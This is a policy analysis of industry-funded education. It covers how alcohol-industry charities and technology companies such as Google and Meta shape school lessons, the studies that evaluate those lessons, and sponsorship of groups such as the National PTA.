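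According to Drinkaware's *Governance, funding and support*, donations are unrestricted, so a company can't reserve its money for a project it likes. No more than two trustees may work in the industry, and a panel of outside experts reviews the medical information. But one of the main risks the trustees list is that donations may fall if the industry "has concerns about how donations are being spent". That risk gives the charity a reason to censor itself, though listing it doesn't show that the charity has done so.

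Ireland's Drinkaware is a separate and much smaller charity. It began as the public brand of an organisation that the Irish alcohol industry set up in 2002. The charity's *Impact Report & Financial Statements 2024* shows income of €738,361 that year, mostly from 32 licence agreements that let donors such as Diageo and Heineken use its logo. The charity sorts most of its funders into tiers by market share.

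Drinkaware's donors must accept conditions that come close to an independence clause. Under these conditions, listed in Drinkaware's *Our funding*, the charity decides how to spend the money and what to say "without any regard for opposing positions from donators", and it refers any attempt to influence it to its unpaid board.

The Talk About Trust, formerly the Alcohol Education Trust, writes the Talk About Alcohol lessons for British schools and depends less on the industry. Its income was £364,893 in the year to September 2025, according to Open Charities' *The Talk About Trust*. *Distilling the curriculum* (van Schalkwyk, Petticrew and colleagues, 2022) reports that corporate partnerships supplied 40 per cent of its money in 2017/18 and 21 per cent two years later. The public register doesn't show the current share. The Charity Commission's *Financial history The Talk About Trust* lists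 only government money separately, which was about 8 per cent of income in 2023/24.

Smashed is a play about under-age drinking, with lessons for teachers to use afterwards. Diageo, the maker of Guinness and Smirnoff, has sponsored it since 2005. When van Schalkwyk and her co-authors studied the programme, its producers claimed to work in more than 23 countries, and its website did not disclose who funded it.

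### What the lessons taught

*Distilling the curriculum* is the main study of these lessons. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues collected teachers' notes, lesson plans, slides and worksheets from Drinkaware in Britain, Talk About Alcohol and Smashed between 2017 and 2019. Two researchers separately listed themes in the material, guided partly by earlier work on industry-funded lessons. They agreed on a single list, used it to reread the material, and considered how the wording, pictures and omissions matched arguments the industry makes elsewhere. The analysis was qualitative, so it can describe how a lesson presents drinking, but not whether other alcohol lessons do the same.

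They found that all three programmes treated alcohol as a normal product that adults enjoy and children must learn to handle. The lessons presented peer pressure and poor choices as the main causes of young people's drinking. The phrase "responsible drinking" appeared 28 times in the 116-page Talk About Alcohol manual. In one Smashed lesson, pupils were asked what influences them and given the weather, the news, friends and Facebook as examples, but not advertising.

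The researchers found one reference to alcohol advertising in all the material, and it was in an optional exercise for pupils to do with their parents. An earlier edition of the same manual briefly covered alcopops and Christmas promotions. The researchers don't know who removed this coverage or why.

A Talk About Alcohol worksheet called "How much is too much? Getting the balance right" has a picture of a seesaw on which zero to two drinks are the right balance and four or more are the wrong one. It leaves out three drinks and doesn't specify the size of a drink. Pupils draw lines from the number of drinks to their likely effects, such as slurred speech, saying something regrettable, getting injured or getting in trouble with the police. These effects all happen the same night, and the exercise doesn't cover what two drinks every evening might do over thirty years.

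Cancer is the most serious omission, because the risk of breast and bowel cancer rises steadily with the amount a person drinks. The table shows what pupils could learn about cancer from each programme.

| Material | Information on cancer |
|---|---|
| Drinkaware, lesson on risks for ages 9 to 11 | None |
| Drinkaware, lesson on risks for secondary schools | "Getting cancer" listed as a long-term harm |
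| Drinkaware, secondary information sheet | A question about bowel, stomach and breast cancer, with a referral to the main website |
| Talk About Alcohol, online picture of the body | Liver cancer only; the body is male |
| Talk About Alcohol, teachers' manual | Several cancers, including breast cancer, but linked to excessive drinking |
| Smashed, British version | None |
| Smashed, New Zealand version | Mouth and throat cancer only |

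The researchers call some of this misinformation. That is fair for the manual, which wrongly suggests that only excessive drinking raises the risk of breast cancer. It is less fair for a lesson for nine-year-olds that doesn't mention cancer, because any lesson for that age has to leave a lot out.

Some of their other readings are also debatable. They criticise a slide in Drinkaware's secondary lesson that reads "Drinking alcohol makes you happy", beside a picture of smiling young adults with drinks. In the primary version, pupils had to say whether they agreed with the statement, and the suggested answers for teachers mentioned depression, self-harm and suicide.

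A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose programmes that the industry funded and promoted, two of which had already been criticised, and did not compare them with a matched set of unfunded lessons. They say they did not aim to measure the difference between funded and unfunded lessons. They did look at summaries of programmes that a systematic review had found potentially effective, and those programmes did not appear to teach alcohol units or "responsible drinking".

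One of those programmes was Life Skills Training, which Philip Morris had promoted to American schools, so lessons can serve an industry's interests and still help pupils.

The content of the lessons also doesn't very closely match how much each charity relied on company funding. The Talk About Trust got a much smaller share of its income from companies than Drinkaware did, yet many of the study's most striking examples came from its manual. Two charities are too few to establish a pattern, but this is at least as consistent with a shared belief in teaching moderation as with pressure from donors.

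### Comparing industry-funded and independent charities

Maani Hessari and colleagues compared all the 2016 Twitter posts from three industry-funded bodies (the two Drinkawares and Australia's DrinkWise) with all those from an independent alcohol charity in each of the same countries. Two people sorted the 1,156 industry-funded posts and 1,649 independent ones by topic.

The industry-funded bodies posted significantly less about marketing, prices, pregnancy and physical illness. They posted more about cutting down, under-age drinking, alcohol units and drink-driving. The researchers had predicted most of this from the industry's list of commitments. They had also predicted that the funded bodies would use pictures to promote new occasions for drinking, but found no evidence of this.

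For cancer, they added posts from 2017 and kept only those that mentioned the risk from alcohol. The two Australian bodies had none, so the comparison covered only the British and Irish ones. Cancer risk came up in 3.1 per cent of posts from the two Drinkawares and 9.5 per cent of posts from two independent charities, Alcohol Concern and Alcohol Action Ireland. The Drinkawares named breast cancer in 9 of their 59 mentions of cancer (15 per cent), compared with 38 of 116 (33 per cent) for the charities.

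Comparing the Drinkawares with independent charities gives better evidence than reading industry-funded material alone. The independent charities wrote in the same format, in the same countries and years, and mentioned cancer about three times as often. Without that comparison, it could be argued that the Drinkawares often left out cancer because a tweet is too short to list every disease, or because all charities find cancer a difficult subject.

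The breast cancer figures are more telling. The independent charities campaign for changes in the law, while the Drinkawares mainly advise drinkers. That difference explains the gap on prices and marketing well, and perhaps some of the gap on cancer, but it doesn't explain why charities that already warn people about cancer would choose different cancers. Women are an increasingly important market for alcohol companies, which gives the industry a motive to keep quiet about breast cancer in particular.

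More than half of Drinkaware's cancer posts in 2016 were about oral cancer, and most of those came early in the year, when new official guidelines had put breast cancer in the news. The researchers find the timing suspicious, but there may be an innocent explanation. If Drinkaware had planned a run of posts on oral cancer, they would reflect one decision rather than dozens, and the statistical test, which treats each post as separate, would overstate the evidence. Four of the posts also inaccurately blamed oral cancer on "excessive" drinking.

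The comparison can't show that money changed anyone's message, because the industry helped create both Drinkawares and neither has an earlier, unfunded period to compare. The industry's main influence may have come at the start, when it helped set up organisations whose job was to change drinkers' behaviour, in which case no company would have needed to interfere later.

Drinkaware disputes this line of research. Some of the same researchers had earlier examined what 27 industry-funded organisations told the public about cancer. According to *Reply to Comment on Maani Hessari*, they found that these organisations denied or omitted the risk, distorted it, or distracted readers from it. In *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware’s website*, Larsen, Wallace and colleagues (2018) objected that the study had ignored the wider information on Drinkaware's site and its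 order and prominence. Larsen worked for Drinkaware. The researchers stood by their findings and pointed to further examples. Each side in such a dispute can choose the paragraphs that suit it, which is harder to do with a study that counts every post.

### Later criticism and the charities' replies

In April 2024 an investigation by the medical journal *The BMJ* found that industry-backed charities were teaching pupils as young as nine in British schools. Universities handed out Drinkaware cups for measuring units, and an industry-backed "freshers' week survival guide" told students to eat before going out and drink plenty of water. Mark Petticrew, a public health researcher at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, said that food had no bearing on long-term harms such as cancer.

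Petticrew also criticised a toolkit for Welsh universities because it left out cancer, heart disease, injury and death. Drinkaware had produced it with the Welsh government and a students' union. Either these partners had adopted Drinkaware's approach, or public bodies were already inclined to omit such harms.

*Alcohol industry conflicts of interest* (Petticrew, van Schalkwyk and Knai, 2025) reproduces two pictures of alcohol's effects on the body that omit cancer. One, from Drinkaware Ireland, shows a male body and also omits fetal alcohol spectrum disorders, the lasting harm that drinking in pregnancy can do to a child. The other, from a Talk About Alcohol workbook, shows the effects of "too much" alcohol. The paper contrasts both with a graphic from the charity Cancer Research UK.

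The contrast is a little unfair, because the Cancer Research UK graphic is only about alcohol and cancer. The workbook may also be old, since its cited web address includes the date October 2015. The pictures are good examples of what the charities have published, but weak evidence of what pupils see now. The article is mainly a policy argument, and it ends by calling on governments to keep the industry out of health policy and on campaigners to promote the closure of bodies such as Drinkaware.

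These criticisms are not fully independent of each other. Petticrew and van Schalkwyk worked on the Twitter study, the study of school lessons and the 2025 article, and *The BMJ* quoted both of them in an investigation that followed from their work. The criticisms may well be right, but no separate team has yet repeated the comparison with its own choice of charities and lessons.

Drinkaware told *The BMJ* that its cups help people see how much they are drinking. It also said that it had quoted directly from the chief medical officers' guidelines, and that these aim to inform people, not to stop them drinking. Van Schalkwyk replied that it had quoted selectively. The guidelines also warn that the risk of cancer increases with any amount of alcohol drunk regularly, as she and her colleagues point out in *What do we know about the alcohol industry’s engagement* (2022), so an accurate quotation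 without this warning is only a partial defence.

Drinkaware's chief executive, Karen Tyrell, said the charity works "with the grain of public opinion" and treats people like adults. The best argument for Drinkaware is probably its reach. People completed its Drinking Check, an online questionnaire based on a World Health Organization test, about 470,000 times in 2025. Three quarters of the results indicated risky drinking, and eight in ten people had never taken an alcohol assessment before. Many of these people drink too much but don't need clinical treatment, so health services often miss them. The industry's involvement helps reach them, because funders such as Tesco and Aldi pass the advice on to their staff.

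### Whether the advice changes how much people drink

Van Schalkwyk and colleagues found no robust, independent evidence that the three school programmes prevent or reduce youth drinking, and could not find a formal evaluation of Drinkaware's lessons. They say that existing evaluations of industry programmes tend to measure how many people have heard a message. That measure does not show whether those people then drink less. John Holmes, professor of alcohol policy at the University of Sheffield, told *The BMJ* that public health researchers were concerned about poor evaluation. He thinks well-designed programmes have a role alongside higher prices and limits on marketing.

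The 2025 article goes too far when it asserts that the industry's health activities don't work, at least for these lessons. They lack good trials, which is different from having a trial that finds no effect. But the lessons have been in schools for many years, and it is fair to say that their providers should have better evidence.

Drinkaware's national surveys show that the share of British drinkers who exceed the guidelines fell from 23 per cent in 2018 to 18 per cent in 2025. Without a comparison, the surveys can't show whether the charity contributed to the fall, because prices, fashions and the pandemic also affected drinking. Deaths caused directly by alcohol reached record levels in the same period.

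In its strategy for 2026 to 2030, Drinkaware aims for two million fewer risky drinkers and promises to evaluate its programmes. A randomised trial would be much more informative than another national survey. Researchers could randomly offer people either the Drinking Check or a leaflet, then ask both groups about their drinking a year later.

### How Ireland told schools to stop using industry lessons

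Movendi, a campaign group, reported that Jan O'Sullivan, then Ireland's education minister, had promised doctors that she would ask schools not to use alcohol industry material. In 2016 her department advised primary schools to avoid it, as a later minister told parliament (Oireachtas, 2022).

Drinkaware nevertheless expanded in secondary schools from 2017, according to Alcohol Action Ireland, the independent charity from the Twitter study. Drinkaware had taught 15,000 pupils in the first three years of secondary school when BreakingNews.ie published *Addiction experts criticise schools using drinks industry funded group*. It was also training teachers, against the advice of the Department of Health and the Health Service Executive, which runs public health services. When newspapers covered this, Drinkaware wrote to head teachers and called the coverage "disinformation", according to the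 Irish Examiner's *Ministers urged to direct schools not to use Drinkaware education programmes*.

On 9 December 2022 the Department of Education told secondary schools, in its *Letter to Principals Alcohol Resources*, that it was "not appropriate" to use material that the alcohol industry had produced or funded, or for teachers to attend training by organisations the industry funds. The letter named Drinkaware as an example. It applied the same guidelines to other industries with a potential conflict of interest. Read literally, that would include a technology company that funds lessons about its own products.

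The department relied only on the conflict of interest and did not claim that Drinkaware's lessons contained errors or had made anyone drink more. This kind of rule is easy to apply, because a head teacher only has to find out who paid, but schools may lose a useful lesson along with the bad ones.

This was easier for Ireland because the state had written its own lessons. But the finished programme, Know the Score, was for pupils of about 15 to 17, while Drinkaware had been teaching younger pupils. When the letter went out, the state had published only one of three units for the younger group and had promised the other two for 2023.

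The minister repeated the advice in January 2023 and cited a further notice to schools about the first three years of secondary education (Oireachtas, 2023). BMJ Group credits the Irish campaign with getting industry-funded programmes out of schools. This fits the Irish Drinkaware's own reports, which include education as one of three core activities for 2023 but cover only research and public outreach for 2024. Drinkaware's education manager retired in April 2024, and the charity does not connect either change with the letter.

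Drinkaware's income fell by only 4 per cent that year, so the companies evidently had reasons to fund it other than getting its lessons into schools.

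## Company-sponsored lessons for children on using the internet

Google writes lessons on internet safety for primary schools and pays children's organisations to adapt them. Meta has sponsored similar lessons for the Girl Scouts. If schools applied Ireland's rule on alcohol lessons to technology, they would have to stop using most of this material. Whether that would be a loss depends on what the lessons leave out, whether sponsorship caused the omissions, and whether pupils learn anything useful.

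### Google's Be Internet Awesome

Google launched Be Internet Awesome in 2017. The free programme has five units, each with a slogan. "Share with Care" is about what to post and who might see it, and "Don't Fall for Fake" is about scams and unreliable information. "Secure Your Secrets" covers passwords and privacy, "It's Cool to Be Kind" covers bullying, and "When in Doubt, Talk It Out" encourages children to ask an adult for help. The first four units come with online games.

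All five units of Google's *Be Internet Awesome* programme are about the child's behaviour. The launch announcement describes the programme as guidance for children learning to "make their own smart decisions online". It names the Family Online Safety Institute among the groups that worked on the lessons. Google helps to fund the institute, which reviewed the lessons before the launch.

By June 2021 the programme had reached 30 countries and 16 languages, and Google was adding 11 lessons, according to THE Journal's *Google Launches SEL Lessons, Educator Resources* (2021). The programme now includes a game world on Roblox and a guide to AI literacy.

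The International Society for Technology in Education, a body for teachers and education companies, awarded the curriculum its seal of quality in June 2026. ISTE (2026) praised the clear structure and the familiar situations in the worksheets. The reviewers judged the lessons partly against the society's own standards, under which pupils should manage their digital identity, protect their data and think about how much time they spend online. Lessons can meet all these standards without mentioning what Google does with a child's data. A teacher can take the seal as a sign that the material is well organised, but the reviewers did not check whether Google had been frank about itself.

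In 2018, *The New York Times* reported criticism of Google's lessons in *Google is teaching children how to act online*. Critics said the lessons gave children the impression that hackers and bullies were the main threat online, and glossed over the personal information that companies like Google collect. The newspaper quoted an analysis from a Canadian graduate student journal that said the curriculum "generally presents Google as impartial and trustworthy". It also noted that Google gave money to groups that had backed the lessons, including the National PTA.

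These critics read the first edition, which Google has since revised. Their complaint about data still matters because that is the subject on which Google's interests and a child's are most likely to conflict. Philip Morris's advertisements similarly left out cigarette marketing. But the critics had no matched set of unfunded lessons to compare with Google's, so they could not tell whether other lessons had the same gap.

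### Highlights, Sesame Workshop and the Girl Scouts

Google's charitable arm, Google.org, has paid other organisations to give this kind of advice to more children. Google pledged $20 million in 2024, and by June 2026 this had grown into an American fund of more than $50 million, according to Google's *Expanding our U.S. digital wellbeing fund*. Some of this money goes to mental health charities, so the total overstates spending on lessons. YouTube and Google.org have also promised more money for a worldwide curriculum for teenagers, according to YouTube's *$20 million to support teens' digital wellbeing worldwide*.

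*Highlights*, a magazine for children aged 6 to 12, published a special edition in 2024 that turned Google's curriculum into puzzles, crafts and stories. Google's *A new commitment to digital wellbeing for kids and teens* says the edition went to more than a million regular subscribers. Reuters, in a report published by KSL, describes a craft in which children make a "sleeping bag" for storing their devices overnight. Seven parents who campaign for limits on children's technology told Reuters that this made it seem normal for children that age to have smartphones. The magazine would not answer detailed questions, but said it designs products that help children "make thoughtful choices".

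The parents' objection is stronger for a six-year-old than for an eleven-year-old. In a 2018 survey of American pupils in grades 4 to 6 (roughly ages 9 to 12), 61 per cent already had their own phone.

The craft also relies on a child to do something that a company could build into its product. *Five Tips After Meta's $17B Teen Safety Settlement* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Meta's settlement with dozens of American states includes overnight blocks and default daily limits of two hours. The settlement does not bind Google, but it shows that an overnight limit is a practical product rule as well as a good family habit.

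Google (2026) announced in April that *Highlights* had sent classroom kits to 10,000 schools and reached one million pupils. Two months later, Google wrote that the magazine had "equipped" these pupils with the skills to be thoughtful digital citizens. Like tobacco companies' counts of schools and children, the number measures reach, and neither announcement includes any results on what the pupils learned.

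Sesame Workshop (2025) used Google.org's money for videos, games, storybooks and workshops in public libraries. The video "Stop, Stretch, and Switch" teaches children to move around when it is time to leave the screen. Other material encourages families to notice how media makes them feel, set boundaries and talk about their habits. Rocio Galarza, who runs Sesame Workshop's American education programmes, said that parents sometimes feel guilty about screen time and that the aim was to support them "with simple strategies".

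Google has ties to Sesame Workshop beyond this grant. It has supported *Sesame Street* broadcasts on public television since January 2024, and YouTube arranged to carry hundreds of full episodes from January 2026. Google also directs families to supervised accounts and parental controls on a Sesame Workshop web page.

Sesame Workshop says that child development researchers, parents and caregivers contributed to the lessons, and denies that Google had any say over them. That may well be true, but Sesame Workshop depends on YouTube to distribute its programmes, which gives it a reason to avoid teaching parents that YouTube's recommendations are part of the problem.

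Rose Bronstein, whose son died by suicide after online bullying, told Reuters that the partnership was like Sesame Street joining Philip Morris to teach children safe smoking. Her comparison captures the conflict of interest, but it is inexact because a child can use a tablet in better or worse ways, while smoking is never safe. Alcohol is a closer parallel, because advice on moderate drinking can be sound and still serve the seller's interests.

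Google had the most direct influence on the Girl Scouts' patch. Google (2025) announced a "Be Internet Awesome Family Challenge" that girls could complete to earn it, and 79,000 have since taken part. The activity sheet, Girl Scouts' *Be Internet Awesome Family Challenge*, uses the five slogans from Google's curriculum unchanged, and the patch carries both organisations' logos. Google plainly determined much of the message, since the Girl Scouts adopted its ready-made curriculum. It is much less clear that the Girl Scouts would otherwise have taught something more critical.

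Meta's Instagram sponsored a separate Girl Scouts curriculum, which leads to a Digital Leadership badge. In one part, middle-school-age girls track their screen time and then "create digital content" about a cause they care about. Brendesha Tynes, who studies children's media at the University of Southern California, told Reuters that "it's almost priming them" to want social media once they are old enough. Meta said it had only a limited role in designing the material.

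### Lessons that discuss what companies do

The curriculum that Meta sponsored does cover companies' conduct. Girls learn how companies take users' data to sell products or "influence you online". According to the Girl Scouts' summary for parents, older girls study the role of algorithms in media bias and false information, and learn to be critical of online advertisements. These lessons concern Meta's own business, which depends on advertising, and they go further than Google's lessons did as critics described them in 2018.

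Sponsored lessons can discuss the industry and still leave the remedy to the child. A girl who learns that an app uses her data to influence her might become more careful, or she might decide that the law should forbid the practice. A lesson that only advises her to be careful is a user-responsibility message, but it begins to support developer obligations if it also covers what companies could be made to change.

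Google also sponsored a Scholastic worksheet on which children practise responding to a pop-up message that offers them a free smartphone. The lesson is a useful warning about scammers. A company has little to lose by sponsoring this kind of warning, because it also wants fewer scams.

Sesame Workshop has also worked with product designers. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Well-Being by Design Fellowship 2024 Case Study* (2024) describes a four-month course that the Center, which is Sesame Workshop's research centre, ran for makers of children's technology and media. One fellow worked on Google Search. The premise of such a course is that designers are partly responsible for children's well-being, although the course is voluntary and imposes no duty on their employers.

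### How 408 teaching resources treat responsibility

A few lessons are too small a sample to show how common each kind is. For *Who Teaches Digital Citizenship?*, Estellés, Doyle and Fraser (2026) collected 408 resources for teachers from 23 organisations and classified each under one of four approaches. They chose material that was free, in English, widely used and cited in academic databases.

Estellés and Doyle (2025) developed these categories in *From safeguarding to critical digital citizenship?* by asking two questions about any lesson. The first is whether it presents a good citizen mainly as someone who behaves responsibly or as someone who takes part in public life and challenges injustice. The second is whether it takes a hopeful or a sceptical view of technology.

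A safeguarding lesson combines personal responsibility with scepticism about technology. It presents the internet as dangerous and teaches that children should be cautious and adults should filter, monitor and restrict what children do online. An equipping lesson also stresses personal responsibility but combines it with optimism about technology. It teaches that pupils will need technology and should learn the skills and good conduct to use it well.

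An empowering lesson presents a hopeful view of what people can do with technology and encourages pupils to question and change the social, political and economic structures behind it. A resisting lesson starts from the view that today's technology is flawed in its basic design because it turns personal data into a product and keeps people under surveillance. It teaches pupils to refuse the technology or organise against it.

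More than 80 per cent of the resources took an equipping approach, 15 per cent an empowering one, about 4 per cent a resisting one and under 1 per cent a safeguarding one. A typical equipping lesson, from Common Sense, teaches that being a good digital citizen "means being safe and responsible online". The researchers conclude that equipping dominates partly because technology companies helped fund or design the resources.

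Their own figures support that conclusion less than one might expect. The table shows eight of the organisations they studied. MediaSmarts (Canada), Childnet (Britain) and Netsafe (New Zealand) are charities. The eSafety Commissioner is an Australian government agency, and Webwise is the Irish government's programme for schools.

| Organisation | Funders and partners listed | Equipping resources | Share |
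|---|---|---|---|
| Netsafe | New Zealand government agencies, Microsoft, Meta and others | 44 of 44 | 100% |
| eSafety Commissioner | Australian government | 41 of 46 | 89% |
| Webwise | Irish public bodies, European Union | 41 of 46 | 89% |
| Childnet | Disney, Google, Microsoft, European Union and others | 26 of 33 | 79% |
| Common Sense | Donations, technology and media partnerships | 58 of 80 | 73% |
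| MediaSmarts | Google, Meta, TikTok, YouTube and telecoms companies | 41 of 61 | 67% |
| Council of Europe | Its own funds, Google | 5 of 11 | 45% |
| Civics of Technology | Its founders and independent donations | 1 of 12 | 8% |

Lessons from two public bodies, the eSafety Commissioner and Webwise, concentrate on pupils' conduct more than those from MediaSmarts, which lists four of the best-known technology brands among its supporters. Nine of the public bodies' 92 resources were empowering, compared with 19 of MediaSmarts' 61. If company money were the main reason that lessons concentrate on conduct, those from public agencies should do so less.

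The result is similar across all sixteen organisations with at least five resources. Eight have listed links to major technology companies, if Common Sense's partnerships count, and 191 of their 246 resources (78 per cent) were equipping, compared with 119 of 143 (83 per cent) for the other eight. Estellés and colleagues say that nine of the sixteen have such links, but do not make clear which is the ninth. Counting any one of the other eight as linked would not raise the linked group's share above the other group's.

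Much of this pattern probably exists because educators tend to focus on the people they teach. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, for example, enforces rules on platforms but also produces classroom material that encourages children to make good choices. An organisation can therefore teach user responsibility without opposing regulation.

Digital citizenship lessons emphasised personal responsibility before Google's curriculum existed, and Estellés and colleagues cite a 2016 doctoral thesis that had already criticised this emphasis. Estellés and Doyle reviewed 75 journal articles on online safety education and found that narrow ideas of citizenship and uncritical views of technology dominated the research too.

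Civics of Technology, an American professional association with no listed company funding, complicates this explanation. Eight of its twelve resources were resisting, including an activity which teaches that "every new technology benefits some and harms others". So teachers can discuss the power of technology companies in class, and the usual emphasis on conduct is a choice. But the association specialises in critical lessons, so its outlook is more likely to explain its lack of company money than to result from it. It also supplied 8 of the 17 resisting resources from the sixteen organisations, so that total depends heavily on one small group.

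Company money may still have effects that this comparison can't detect. The researchers included only widely used resources, which are easier for organisations with more money to produce. Critical groups without sponsors may therefore have stayed too small to be included. Estellés and colleagues also argue that governments have encouraged companies to fill gaps in the curriculum. If this led public agencies to adopt the industry's way of thinking, comparing funded lessons with public ones would understate the industry's influence.

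Industry funding is hard to separate from public funding. Netsafe takes public money as well as support from Microsoft and Meta, and Childnet has had money from both the European Union and Google. Some entries are vague, such as "grants; donations" for an American child protection charity, so an organisation may have a technology company among its donors even if none is listed. The researchers caution that the links they found are not "evidence of direct corporate control" over any resource.

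The sorting has problems too. After the team had practised on some resources together, one author coded most of the rest and discussed the unclear cases with the others. The paper gives no figure for how often two people agreed. Many resources mixed approaches, but each could go into only one category.

The categories also don't exactly match the dispute over responsibility. One Common Sense lesson that the researchers quote as empowering teaches that algorithms show people views they already agree with. It then encourages pupils to "escape the filter bubble" by questioning their own opinions, which still leaves the remedy to the user. Some equipping lessons cover persuasive design or data collection and end with advice on being more aware. Counting the lessons that mention what a company should have to do would answer the critics' question more directly.

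The sample may also be becoming outdated. Common Sense Media (2025) has replaced its curriculum for younger pupils, and the two Common Sense lessons that the researchers quote date from 2019 and 2020. The study covers only English-language material, so it leaves out most of the world's schools, including many in countries where governments may teach the subject differently.

### A randomised trial of Be Internet Awesome

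Lessons about conduct are useful only if they improve it, whoever pays for them, and there were already reasons to doubt that they do. Renaud and Prior's *The “Three M’s” Counter-Measures to Children’s Risky Online Behaviours* cites a 2020 review of online safety programmes, which found that many of the messages were suboptimal, especially those on sexual exploitation and sexting.

Google commissioned the Crimes Against Children Research Center at the University of New Hampshire to evaluate its curriculum. Lisa Jones and her colleagues there ran what they describe as the first rigorous trial of any digital citizenship programme. They contacted about 5,000 American schools, and 19 replied. They paired 18 of these by grade levels, ethnic mix and the share of pupils entitled to free or reduced-price lunches, then randomly chose one school in each pair to teach the lessons during the 2018–19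 school year. The other schools were to wait until the trial was over.

Two schools withdrew, and errors in pupils' identity numbers made the data from two more unusable, which left seven schools in each group. The researchers surveyed pupils before the lessons and again 6 to 12 weeks after the lessons ended, and could match both surveys for 1,072 pupils in grades 4 to 6. They adjusted the results for how pupils answered the first survey and, in most cases, for their grade level.

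The table gives odds ratios, as in the study of anti-smoking campaigns, so 1 means no difference between the groups. "Catfishing" is pretending to be someone else online to deceive people, and a "digital footprint" is the trail of information a person leaves online.

| What the researchers measured | Pupils who had the lessons, compared with those who had not |
|---|---|
| Knew what "catfishing" means | 1.99 |
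| Knew what "digital footprint" means | 2.09 |
| Could pick out signs of a safe website | 2.07 |
| Knew what "hacker" and "trolling" mean | No significant difference |
| Felt they knew what to do if someone was mean online | 1.34 |
| Felt they knew what to do if something online upset them | 1.54 |
| Protected their own and others' privacy | No significant difference |
| Asked a parent for help or advice | No significant difference |
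| Behaved considerately online, on an eight-question scale | No significant difference |
| Had been rude, spread rumours or posted hurtful pictures | 1.96, not significant |

Pupils learned some vocabulary and became more confident, but the researchers found no improvement in how pupils behaved. The evidence that they became more confident is also fairly weak. The study tested about fifteen outcomes, so roughly one would probably look significant by chance, and the result for dealing with meanness only just passed the usual threshold for significance.

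Pupils who had the lessons were more likely to report harassing others, although this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers relied on what children said about themselves, so the lessons might also have made pupils quicker to recognise a remark as rude and admit to it.

The trial was small and may have missed real benefits. Only 53 per cent of the pupils used social media, so many had no posts to make private. At least two of the comparison schools taught their own internet safety lessons, which would narrow any gap. At the start, pupils in the schools that taught Google's lessons were already more likely to own phones and knew more of the vocabulary.

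Other programmes have reported better results on privacy. *A systematic review of school‐based interventions to promote digital resilience in children* describes one study in which pupils who had taken lessons were more likely than a control group to change their online profiles, for example by altering privacy settings. Lessons can probably change some habits, at least among children who have online profiles.

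Google's *Helping kids be safe, confident online explorers*, from 2021, gives a rosier account of the trial than the published results do. It says that pupils improved in "being civil online", judging websites and responding confidently to cyberbullying. The published results support the claims about websites and cyberbullying. Civility scores rose slightly among pupils who had the lessons and fell among the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper was still under peer review when Google wrote this, so the company may have relied on an earlier analysis. Google did not mention that the researchers had found no effect on privacy habits or on asking parents for help, though it did say that they had recommended areas where children needed more guidance.

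The researchers published these disappointing results about their sponsor's product, whereas the firm that evaluated Life Skills Training for the tobacco companies never published its findings. Google's funding therefore led to a better outcome in this respect, and perhaps came with better terms. Jones has also evaluated a Common Sense Media programme with funding from that organisation. In a disclosure on Children and Screens' *Lisa M. Jones, PhD*, she says that the organisation's staff helped design the survey and would comment on results, but had no part in collecting or analysing the data or submitting papers to journals.

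Jones and her colleagues suggest that established anti-bullying programmes might reduce cyberbullying more than separate lessons on being kind online. A school that took this advice would have less use for Google's lessons but would still be teaching children how to behave.

The trial did not test the second step in the critics' argument, because the researchers did not ask pupils whom they held responsible when something went wrong online. Two more questions in the final survey, one about blame and one about whether companies should have to change their apps, would have shown whether a term of Google's lessons made children more inclined to blame themselves.

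## Meta and TikTok funding of parent and child safety groups

A company that sponsors lessons can present its advice to children. When it funds a parent association or a child safety charity, it may also get an endorsement that parents, journalists and legislators can mistake for an independent opinion. Meta and TikTok have both funded the National PTA, an American parent-teacher association with more than 20,000 local branches.

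### The National PTA and Instagram Teen Accounts

In September 2024 Meta launched Instagram Teen Accounts, which give teenagers protective settings by default and let parents supervise them. Critics, including some in Congress, said Meta was trying to weaken support for new online child safety laws. Meta's announcement quoted Yvonne Johnson, the president of the National PTA, who said that the association "applauds Meta for launching Instagram Teen Accounts". Johnson also appeared at the launch event in New York.

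The announcement did not mention that Meta was a national sponsor of the PTA, as Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Meta's Spin Machine on Kids and Social Media* pointed out in August 2025. The PTA also worked with Meta on a parents' guide to Instagram and held Meta-sponsored events across the country to promote the safeguards. The PTA kept promoting the safeguards after *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that they had failed to shield teenagers from content about sex, alcohol and drugs.

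Meta supported the launch with a report from Trust, Transparency & Control Labs on the company's consultations with teenagers and parents. The Labs are a unit of Meta and their reports carry its logo, but in 2021 Meta had described them to Ireland's data protection regulator as an "external collaboration".

According to The Next Web, companies cite the groups' quotes in regulatory filings and testimony to Congress. The documented examples mostly involve guides and partnerships rather than quotes. The clearest is a 2023 court declaration by Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, supporting the trade association NetChoice in its lawsuit to stop a Utah law regulating social media. Davis cited ConnectSafely's parents' guide to Instagram as evidence of Meta's commitment to teenagers' safety. She said that Meta "collaborates" with ConnectSafely but did not mention that Meta funds it.

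In Utah, a company used advice for parents to argue against a law on its own conduct, which is what critics of the funding fear. A judge temporarily blocked the law in 2024, but the Tech Transparency Project gives no evidence that the guide influenced the ruling.

### What Meta got from the National PTA

Some details of Meta's arrangement with the PTA came out in a federal lawsuit in California, in which school districts accuse Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google of making addictive products and failing to warn about them. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief the districts filed that November, quotes internal company documents.

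Meta paid the PTA $110,000 in 2018, partly from its marketing budget. In return, Instagram became an official partner of the PTA's Back to School Week and got a web page for its educational material. The PTA also emailed about 16,000 presidents of its school branches and about 150,000 members, and the deal included events at nearly 200 schools. Meta's staff wanted partners that could "be a public validator" for the company. According to one document, they chose the PTA because working with it was the way to "connect with parents at scale."

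Meta paid the children's publisher Scholastic $135,000 in the same year to send Instagram's materials to 20,000 classrooms.

These payments look at least as much like marketing as like an attempt to head off regulation. McQue (2026), in *Project Gryffindor*, found the same mixture of motives in a later programme in which Meta works directly with schools. Meta said it had launched the programme to keep teenagers safe, but McQue reported from internal documents that it was a plan to get more schoolchildren using Instagram. A 2023 slide deck listed in Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026) includes the suggestion that Instagram "use school networks as a lever for acquisition". A parents' guide can serve both purposes, because it teaches families to set limits on an app while treating the app as a normal part of growing up.

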